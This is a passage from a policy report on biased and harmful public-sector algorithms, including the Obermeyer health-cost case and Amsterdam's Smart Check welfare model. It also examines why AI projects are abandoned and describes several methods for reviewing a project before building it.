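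The score did not measure need, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who only compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

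The fault was in choosing spending as the target. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on the likely reasons, which include problems with transport, work and childcare that keep poorer patients from appointments, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, even an accurate forecast of spending will understate how ill Black patients are.

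To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% figure shows the size of the gap, and no retrained model achieved it.

The researchers also trained three models of their own on the hospital's records, using the same method each time and changing only the target. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3% and their share of the hospital's total costs and illness.

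| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which suits a programme meant for the sick.

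Doctors did much less to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the comparison is rough, but it gives reason to doubt that human oversight during use will make up for a bad target.

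When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

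Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", where a label is the value of the target variable recorded for each person in the training data. They add that choosing a good label takes knowledge of the field and room to experiment. The 84% figure comes from past records, and the improved version was still planned for a future release when they published. The repair also leaves in place the programme's assumption that the sickest patients gain most from extra care, although some may be too ill for a nurse's phone call to help.

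Whether replacing cost with illness as the target changed the programme's purpose depends on who was using it and why. The programme was meant partly to save money, and for an insurer that cares only about savings, cost is the goal itself. Replacing it would then be a change of purpose, which is closer to what critics of the decision to build are asking for. The researchers answer that these programmes do not lower costs across the board. They work by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care. A hospital with this aim had picked a poor proxy for it, so it could change the target without giving up the purpose.

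The company could probably have found the problem sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for comparing possible targets on data from the same health-spending case. The method needed records from only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify the target that would produce the least bias. A developer could run a check like this before releasing a product, but only if it already suspected the target and had data on health as well as cost.

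### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the best-documented case in which repair failed. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of it in 2025. Amsterdam had given them versions of the model and agreed to run their tests on the city's own data.

City officials had humane reasons for trying. Caseworkers already decided which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who could demand bank statements, call people in for questioning and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who used to investigate fraud, told the reporters that in those cases the city had "wrongly harassed people". Missed overpayments also did harm, because people had to pay the money back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To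 Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep vulnerable residents out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

The city expected the model to flag fewer people and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought up to 125 people would avoid debt collection. Officials also knew what could go wrong. A national algorithm had helped the Dutch government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood and gender as signs of risk.

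Smart Check had far more safeguards than most public algorithms. Its designers chose an explainable model and left out gender, nationality and age, along with details such as postcodes that might stand in for them. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer, an outside commission and Deloitte, all of whom approved. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the tool in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes three human checks. One employee would decide whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much.

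The welfare recipients' advisory committee, the Participation Council, had seen the plans in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to drop age and several other variables. After two more meetings, the council still wanted the experiment to end because of the concerns about fundamental rights and proportionality described earlier. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed to the experiment. He thought the group was too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

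#### The correction for bias

The city tested the first model in 2022 on applications from the previous year. Experts checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that the results depended on the measure of fairness.

| Measure, first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
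|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures. On the fourth, which counts only the people it flagged, a larger share of the Dutch applicants had been flagged wrongly. The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

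The team corrected this by *reweighting*, which means making some past cases count more in training and others less. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The team can give each of those 60 non-Western applicants a weight of 0.83 and each of the other 40 a weight of 1.25, so that the weights in each set add up to 50. Among Western applicants, the 40 who needed investigation get a weight of 1.25 and the other 60 get 0.83. The model then trains on data in which the two groups are equally likely to need investigation.

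In the city's tests, this removed most of the gap between nationalities, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, the digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still unfair to migrant women, and that nobody would easily notice. He told the reporters that the city had applied every responsible AI tool to "fundamentally a bad idea".

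#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at identifying applications that deserved a check. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

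A further repair might have fixed part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people, and a model trained on such a mixture scores ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. According to the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse's own analysis reports that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening for the whole pilot, which would have left the city with only older figures for comparison.

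De Koning and others on the team asked for about 12 more months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later told the council that he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with so much bias.

The city estimated that the attempt had cost about €535,000, less than a quarter of the savings it had hoped to make in one year. The experiment was a reasonable gamble on those figures, if the savings projection was sound and if one leaves aside the people in the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents personally.

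After stopping, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to that process. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had always called the existing system discriminatory.

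### When a system can be repaired

The two cases differ in several ways that affect how far later changes could help. Together they suggest that repair is plausible when three conditions hold:

1. People accept the purpose, including most of those the system will affect.
2. Somebody can measure a better target.
3. The repaired system does better than existing practice.

Extra care for the sick easily meets the first condition. A patient whom the algorithm selects by mistake is offered help and can decline it, whereas an applicant whom Smart Check selected by mistake could have an investigator come to their home.

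Acceptance cannot mean unanimity, because someone will object to almost any public project. But objections can be sorted by whether they would still apply to a perfect system. The Participation Council feared discrimination, which a better model might have reduced. It also thought it disproportionate to score every applicant when so few were committing fraud, and greater accuracy would not have changed that. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which covers research on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions, similarly reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of the idea.

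A perfect Smart Check would be a hard case for its critics too, because it would have spared many innocent people an investigation. Critics would have to explain why scoring everyone is worse than letting caseworkers suspect the wrong people. They might fear, for example, that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility for decisions, but they would need to argue for that objection. The pilot did not settle this dispute. It failed because the model was biased and inaccurate, which is not evidence that the purpose was wrong.

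The two cases differ more on the second condition. The hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests that showed how ill people were, so the researchers could check spending against a measure closer to need. Amsterdam had only the outcomes of past investigations. Its target was whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that its staff labelled cases subjectively. Nobody had an independent record of which applicants had made serious errors. The city could have created one by investigating a random sample, but that would have intruded on many people who had given no cause for suspicion.

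Amsterdam therefore never tried changing the target, the repair that worked in the health case. It changed the weight of each record instead. Its failure is evidence against reweighting as a fix for unreliable records, but much weaker evidence about whether a different target would have worked.

The third condition matters because an organisation can repair a system and still have no use for it. With the health tool, the patients who actually enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, whereas an equal number chosen by worst predicted health would have accounted for 7.6%. This large improvement is simulated, and only a trial could show whether patients became healthier. Smart Check looked better than caseworkers in the city's tests and lost that advantage in the pilot. Anyone who claims to have repaired a system should show results from live use, with the old process running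 alongside.

A team can also satisfy the second condition by quietly changing the purpose. Passi and Barocas discuss US universities that use prediction to get the most from their financial aid. A university can give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, or split the money into four discounts that attract wealthier students who will pay the rest of their fees. Over four years, the four students bring in an extra $240,000. Even if the model predicted perfectly how each applicant would respond to a discount, poorer students would still lose. Jack Cook, whom they cite, observes that the results would differ if the university asked for the most diverse class that would reach a certain graduation rate. That would be a better target, but only because the university had changed its goal. If a team can fix the target only by persuading its managers to change the goal, the repair has to happen at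 the stage where critics of the decision to build say it should.

Two cases cannot show how often repair works. The test also fits them partly because it was drawn from them, so it needs to be tried on other cases. Neither case is typical. Both became well known because outsiders obtained data that organisations usually keep private, and a company willing to share its records or work with its critics may also be more willing to repair its product. Both systems rank individuals for a public service, which is quite different from what a chatbot or a facial recognition camera does. Smart Check had only one short pilot. With another year, its team might have found a version that was fair and accurate, or might have spent more money to reach the same result.

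Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, suggest two warning signs that are visible before anyone tries a repair. The first is that ethnicity or another demographic trait influences nearly every piece of information the model could use, and the second is that earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. In such cases, they argue, an algorithm would "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". They give predictive policing as an example of a problem that a more accurate model would not solve. The first sign would have been worrying in the health case too, where race affected access to care and therefore spending, yet a better target removed most of the measured bias. So it is better to treat these signs as reasons to look hard for an independent measure than as proof that none exists.

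The invented city from earlier in this report could test what its purpose is by changing what happens after a flag. Suppose it trains the model to find forms with costly mistakes, and a caseworker phones each flagged applicant to help correct them while payments continue. The cleaner with three jobs would get a call instead of six weeks without money. The city would still prevent most overpayments caused by honest error, and residents would have less reason to fear applying. If officials rejected this change because it would let fraudsters off, they would show that the purpose had always been to catch fraud, and anyone who objected to that purpose would still object.

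## What stops AI projects in practice

When nobody can repair a harmful system, the remaining option is to stop it. Critics who want projects reviewed at the decision to build hope that ethical objections can stop harmful ones before work begins. But organisations also drop projects because they run out of money, lack data or fear a lawsuit. If practical reasons like these end most of the projects that never reach the public, an ethical argument may not be the best way to stop a harmful one.

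### Six categories of reasons

Chappidi and Singh began by reviewing literature on why organisations decide against AI systems or abandon them. They also read journalism, industry reports and civil society material, because academic databases can miss practical reasons. They checked the first 50 results of each search and kept 48 sources, followed citations to 32 more, and added 80 from searches on particular topics. They sorted the reasons into six categories.

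To see which reasons mattered in real cases, they used the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. In October 2025 it held 2,109 entries. They searched for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" in the field that records how an organisation responded, and found 143 entries. They removed 52 that did not involve an AI system or in which the organisation had not actually abandoned the system. Of the 91 abandoned systems that remained, 77 had already been deployed.

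Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners recruited through professional networks such as LinkedIn and Slack. The 28 who qualified described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. For each project, respondents ticked every reason that applied.

| Category | Examples | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
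|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy, misuse, job losses | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from employees, users or campaigners | 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection law, liability, copyright | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | Missing data, a target variable nobody can measure, poor performance | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | New priorities, no senior sponsor, clients who do not want the product | 10 | 9 |
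| Resource constraints | High costs, too little expertise, a cheaper product on the market | 4 | 9 |

These counts come from the paper's summary table. For the incident cases, the paper's text instead gives 48 for stakeholder feedback, 38 for legal concerns, 26 for development problems and 3 for organisational dynamics. The paper also gives two different lists of reasons for one survey project, which could change four of the survey counts by one each. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern.

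One complaint can fall into two categories. A complaint about bias is an ethical concern, but it is also stakeholder feedback if the organisation took it seriously only because outsiders raised it.

### Public scandals and private cancellations

Much of the table's apparent contrast, with ethics mattering a great deal in public and very little inside organisations, comes from how the researchers found their cases. A system enters an incident database because somebody reported a harm or a controversy, so ethical concerns unsurprisingly appear in 81 of the 91 cases. Incident reports also lean towards systems already in use, which helps explain why 77 of the 91 ended after deployment. Outsiders seldom see budgets, so resource constraints are probably undercounted.

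A project that managers reject in a meeting has no users to complain about it and may leave no documents. The survey covers some of these projects. Six of the 12 abandoned projects ended before or during data collection, five ended while the team was retraining or evaluating a model, and only one reached deployment.

One of the six was a plan to identify high-risk labour operations at sea. The team had no reliable record of which vessels had offended, and stopped while still defining the task. The respondent also ticked discrimination, privacy and loss of human autonomy, and reported that people consulted on the project had advised against building it. The respondent was not asked which reason was decisive.

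The survey is also very small, and its participants were volunteers. Ethical concerns figured in 3 of the 12 abandoned projects and in none of the 5 that continued. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share of abandoned projects with such concerns could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Many of the projects were also unlikely to provoke an ethical objection that could stop them. One summarised notifications for software engineers, and another extracted concepts from text. To measure how well ethical objections work, researchers would need a sample of harmful projects and a record of who objected to each. The survey has neither, so it cannot show that ethical arguments are weak.

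The study also cannot show what a go/no-go review would achieve, because most respondents described no formal process for deciding whether to build. It does show that some organisations stop projects before deployment for reasons that incident databases would miss. Sometimes those reasons were visible well before anyone acted on them. For example, two teams that lacked trustworthy labels for their data did not stop until they were working on the model.

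The reasons people give may not be their real ones. The researcher described earlier steered his team away from facial identification for ethical reasons, but told his managers that the team was too small. A survey of those managers would have recorded a resource constraint. Organisations also have reasons to be selective about what they disclose. Critics had faulted Stanford University's language model Alpaca for producing misinformation, but when Stanford took it offline, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running, according to Chappidi and Singh.

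### How campaigns end a system

Where ethical objections do stop a system, they often take a long time. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, of which 24 had succeeded in at least one place. They chose cases with enough public documents to build a timeline, and only cases in which somebody had objected to a harm. The study therefore cannot compare ethical reasons with others, but it shows how an objection turns into a decision. The campaigns went through six phases, though not always in this order and not always through all of them:

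- **Discovery.** People learn that a system exists or that it does harm.
- **Diagnosis.** Critics test the system or request documents about it.
- **Dissemination.** They publicise what they have found.
- **Dialogue.** The system's owner responds, sometimes by disputing the evidence.
- **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, keeps it unchanged or abandons it, or a court or new law forces the owner to stop.
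- **Death.** The organisation moves to another process, and people whom the system harmed may seek redress.

In February 2017, Pittsburgh began a trial of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen. The public did not find out until October 2018, when the researchers involved published a paper. Students filed records requests and later organised a petition. In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, the city said the trial had ended, and the council banned predictive policing that September.

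The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States gave up its chatbot, Tessa, much faster. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice, such as counting calories, that could trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused the activist of lying and then withdrew the comment. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down, but the chatbot had been available for 15 months by then.

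Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations use to make decisions about people. Anyone can try a chatbot and post the result, whereas a benefits claimant may not know that an algorithm is involved. Chatbots are also easy to switch off, while an agency that stops using its benefits algorithm has to train people to do the assessments.

Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, and few publicly explained why. Those who did often cited the harm, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts also influenced the decision. Court cases took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before the state agreed to a settlement over its care formula.

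Stopping a system late does not undo what it has done. In most cases where a system was stopped after deployment, its owners did not revisit decisions already made with it. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing.

Campaigners can stop a system before it is deployed if they hear of the plan in time. Missouri published its proposed formula for deciding who qualified for home care and invited comments. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimated that many would lose care. The state dropped the formula before using it. Their objection was ethical, and it worked early because the state had published the formula and critics could test it.

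### Cancelled public systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers cancellations of any kind, whereas Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns. It lists 61 automated systems, found through experts and keyword searches, that had been paused or cancelled by September 2020, almost all by public authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Some used machine learning, and others applied simpler rules.

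Authorities stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and only three during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or suspensions that came before any known use. Most of these concerned facial recognition, and some of the police forces involved may already have tried it. The bans are evidence that moral and political objections can prevent deployment, although many followed years of campaigning.

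Redden and colleagues counted every reason that seemed to contribute to a cancellation:

| Reason | Number of systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials were concerned about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
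| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with purchasing or ownership | 6 |

The table omits two smaller categories. Doubts about effectiveness are the most common reason, well ahead of officials' own concerns about privacy and fairness. But ethical pressure also reached officials through protest, the press and the law. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, which had more to do with campaigning than with fear of lawsuits. Redden and colleagues warn that the influence of media coverage is particularly hard to establish.

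In April 2020 the Los Angeles police chief said the force would stop using PredPol, a predictive policing product, because the pandemic had strained its finances. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had campaigned against the software for years, and its coordinator thought the campaign had caused the decision. An official audit had also criticised the force's data-driven policing. The budget may have been the deciding factor, or it may have allowed the chief to drop an unpopular product without conceding that his critics were right.

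New York City's business chatbot is a clearer case of a project stopped by both criticism and cost. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that in tests in 2024, the chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Mayor Eric Adams defended it and promised improvements, and the city added warnings. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would scrap the "functionally unusable" chatbot, which he said had cost around half a million dollars, to help close a budget gap. It was offline by early February. A member of his transition team had read the reports on its mistakes and suggested it as a possible saving. The journalists' evidence helped stop the chatbot, but only after about two years and a change of mayor.

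### Stopped systems that return

Some of these endings were temporary, local or partial. Chappidi and Singh left many systems out of their count because the owners later brought them back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then resumed operations in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its hiring software but kept selling the rest of the product.

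A product can also survive the loss of its most famous customer. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica after Los Angeles stopped using it. SoundThinking, which also sells technology to police forces, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintained versions of the software when Johnson and colleagues wrote. They count PredPol among their 24 abandoned systems because at least one customer gave it up, but it has not been abandoned for people in any city that still uses it.

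An organization may drop one AI system but keep pursuing the idea behind it. Los Angeles County used past cases to test a tool that scored children's risk of serious harm, and dropped it partly because 95% of its alarms were false. The county official who reported on the test also objected that the vendor kept the tool's workings secret. But he recommended that the county keep exploring predictive tools, and officials began to consider building their own.

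Projects abandoned because of practical obstacles are especially likely to return, because those obstacles can disappear. Respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey said their organisations might revive abandoned projects if staff had more time or if the organisation found the right partners. In three of the 12 cases, the organisation stopped partly because buying a product or paying someone else to build it would be cheaper or easier. Those organisations may still have used AI for the same purpose.

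### Using practical obstacles against harmful projects

Chappidi and Singh suggest, based on their cases, that people who want to stop a harmful project could point out what it will cost to collect enough data, maintain the system, or deal with lawsuits and protests. An employee in the invented city who cannot persuade the welfare director that scoring every applicant is wrong might still get the project cancelled by estimating its cost, including rechecking the old case files and paying staff to handle appeals.

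Organisations drop many AI projects before launch. In a survey by S&P Global (2025), the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The more than 1,000 respondents, in North America and Europe, named cost, data privacy and security as the main obstacles (CIO Dive, 2025). But the figures do not show how many of the abandoned projects would have harmed anyone.

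The case for this tactic is stronger for missing data and cost than for legal exposure. In Chappidi and Singh's survey, data problems ended several projects before anyone had built a model. Hackney, a London borough, did not find this problem until it piloted a system to identify children at risk of maltreatment. Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019) reports that the council ended the work after the pilot because the data were more limited than it had expected and the benefits had not appeared. By then the council had paid the vendor more than £360,000.

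Fear of breaking the law could also stop a project early, but the survey includes only one or two examples of this. Lawsuits usually come after the harm. Australia's "robodebt" scheme sent thousands of people incorrect demands to repay benefits and ran for nearly four years before the government stopped it.

Practical obstacles often fail to stop a project, too. Survey respondents thought five projects should have ended but didn't, and all five had the kinds of problems that ended other projects. One respondent, working on a system to extract details from leases, warned that the AI might make things up, but said the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". As with the engineers discussed earlier, the person who saw the problem lacked the authority to act on it.

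Poor returns do not always end a project either. In 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began using an algorithm to look for false claims for advance welfare payments. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department was still using it about five years later, although it had brought in very little money and the department admitted that it was flagging some people disproportionately. The Independent reports that the same department dropped at least six AI prototypes, including one meant to speed up disability payments by summarising evidence for decision letters. That tool might also have made mistakes, but it was meant to help claimants.

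Cost, data and law stop projects that are expensive, difficult or legally risky, and many useful projects are all three. This is the main objection to relying on them. Spokane, in Washington State, adopted a tool intended to keep people from being jailed only because they could not afford bail. Staff turnover, software faults and trouble connecting the tool to state court records ended the project after nearly three years, and officials replaced it with a simpler tool that needed less information.

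Public resistance can also end a well-meant project. Boston's schools planned to use an algorithm to make bus schedules and starting times fairer across the city, but they had not consulted parents from the outset. Many parents protested that the new times would disrupt their work and family lives, and the mayor cancelled the plan.

Missing data may even favour the more harmful of two projects. The invented city has years of records on claims that investigators corrected, so it can train a fraud tool cheaply. It has no comparable records of residents who qualified for help but never applied. If the city built whatever its data made easiest, it would search for false claims and not for unclaimed benefits. Someone would have to argue that finding unclaimed benefits was a purpose worth the extra expense.

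An organisation that stops a project for practical reasons should therefore also record any ethical objections to it. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down what would have to change before they revive an abandoned system. If the invented city records only the price as its reason for dropping its fraud tool, a later director could restart the project as soon as a vendor offers a discount. If the city also records that residents objected to scoring every applicant, the director would at least know that a discount does not resolve their objection.

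## Reviews held before a project begins

A written record of objections helps an organisation that has already dropped a project, but asking for objections before work starts may help it avoid the project altogether. Researchers and a US government agency have published several methods for reviewing a project at this stage. The methods are voluntary, and there is little evidence so far of their effects.

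### The Situate AI Guidebook

The most detailed method, *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), is for public agencies. The researchers designed it with 32 people in the United States between November 2022 and June 2023. Seven were agency leaders, seven built or analysed AI tools for an agency, seven were frontline workers or social work students with field experience, and 11 were community advocates, including some who support parents in the child welfare system. Four of the 19 agencies the researchers approached took part, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

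Each participant pictured an agency discussing ideas for algorithms, deciding whether to develop one, or deciding whether to adopt one built by others. They then listed the questions the agency should discuss. The researchers showed them earlier participants' questions only afterwards, so that their first ideas would be their own. Between sessions, the researchers merged duplicates and sorted the questions into topics, and participants in later sessions commented on a draft of the whole process. This work produced 132 questions in four groups.

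| Group | Questions | Example, in simplified form |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | If the tool did its job perfectly, what problems might it create elsewhere? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people it affects take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the meaning of a recorded category changed over the years? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Who will monitor the tool, and how does that team compare with the ideal one? |

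Imagining that a tool works perfectly is a good way to find harms that come from its purpose, because nobody can answer those concerns by promising to make the tool more accurate.

Kawakami and colleagues suggest that an agency work through the questions in four stages:

1. The agency appoints a facilitator, who picks one or more groups of questions and invites people to a workshop. AI specialists may be enough for the data questions, but the societal and legal ones also need people such as frontline workers and lawyers.
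2. The attendees discuss a shortlist, such as 19 of the 52 questions about goals, and can add others. The facilitator notes disagreements and any questions that nobody can answer yet.
3. The facilitator writes a report that gives a recommendation, the reasons for it, any further work needed to support it, and the main counter-arguments with a response to each.
4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments at public meetings and online, and announces what it will do about people's concerns.

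The attendees do not have to agree. An early draft required consensus, but participants thought this impractical because people in an agency have different values and goals. The agency's leaders make the final decision and can ignore the recommendation.

The advocates helped write the questions, but the current version of the guidebook is mainly for discussions among an agency's staff. Kawakami and colleagues say they need to do more work before it can support discussions with residents. They also report no case in which an agency used it to decide on a real proposal, although the four agencies planned to try it.

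### Comparing several ideas at once

Reviewers who consider only one proposal may judge it too favourably. Earlier design research found that people rate a design higher, and hesitate more to criticise it, when they see it alone than when they see it beside others. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) therefore developed a workshop in which a team assesses several AI concepts in parallel.

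Each concept gets a one-page card that lists who would pay for, use and run the system, who else it would affect, and what data it needs. Team members first work alone, rating each concept high, medium or low on 15 questions about things such as its value to users, its running costs, the severity of its errors and its potential to harm society. They then compare ratings and agree where to put each concept on a grid of risk against benefit.

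Jung and colleagues tested the workshop on 15 professionals with at least two years' experience developing AI products. Four teams played the staff of an imaginary education company and considered six invented concepts. All four teams put the same two concepts in the worst position on the grid, high risk and low benefit. One would have graded teachers using classroom cameras, test scores and student evaluations, and the other would have monitored students' faces and posture for signs of cheating. The teams usually put the concepts for a careers adviser and a programming tutor in the best position.

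The researchers did not mention ethics during recruitment, so the result does not depend on volunteers who came to discuss ethics. But the riskier concepts drew partly on publicised incidents, so experienced professionals may simply have recognised notorious ideas. Also, nobody's budget or job depended on the outcome.

The teams agreed quickly on risks but argued longer about benefits, because a tool that saves teachers time may do little for the school that pays for it. They also tended to rework a weak concept instead of dropping it. For example, one participant suggested turning an automatic essay marker into a tool that shows teachers sample essays for comparison.

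A team that compares only AI concepts could pick the best of six and still do worse than it would without AI. It could avoid this by also writing a card for an alternative that doesn't use AI, such as hiring another teacher.

### Reviews within a larger process

Other methods make the early review one step in a longer programme. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) puts it at the start of an internal audit, which a company's employees carry out while their colleagues develop a product. The auditors first write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its likely effects on society. An internal board with varied members examines the proposal and records its views. The audit continues through later stages, and the company can use the findings to abandon the product if the risks outweigh the benefits.

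Most of these researchers worked at Google, and they note that employees can see data and plans that companies hide from outside auditors. They illustrate the method with two imaginary clients. One wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when customers smile. Even the booth could exclude autistic people and people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a straight face. The examples show how to do the review, but they cannot show whether auditors could stop a product that their employer expected to profit from.

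The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a go/no-go decision in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. In the map function, an organisation sets out a system's purpose, the people it could affect, and its expected benefits, financial costs and other drawbacks. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. In a companion playbook, NIST also suggests looking for alternatives that use no AI or no technology at all.

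However, each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so two companies could map the same harms, reach opposite decisions and both be following the framework. NIST expects executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk, but it also makes everyone involved with a system jointly responsible for judging whether AI is appropriate. Each person can then easily leave that judgment to someone else.

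The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, which the research institute Data & Society published in May 2026 with a coalition of public agencies, is a guide for city staff who want to hear from the residents a system would affect before they adopt it. Staff work with community organisations to hold two sessions, one to explain AI and another to discuss the proposed system. The institute recommends interpreters, childcare and gift cards for those who attend. It wants the sessions to happen while the agency is still defining the problem, but also suggests them for pilots, systems already in use and public crises.

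The residents' comments may point to a better way to solve the problem. But the process ends with a public report on their concerns and does not require anyone to decide whether to proceed. Data & Society developed the toolkit over 18 months of piloting but published no results with it, so it is unclear whether the sessions changed or stopped any project. Of these methods, only the concept workshop has a published account of how people behaved when they used it, and that test used imaginary products.

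### Whether the target and the data fit the decision

A group can agree on a worthwhile goal and still approve a model that predicts the wrong thing. To prevent this, Coston and Kawakami suggest that reviewers imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, decide what they would ask it, and compare that question with what the records contain.

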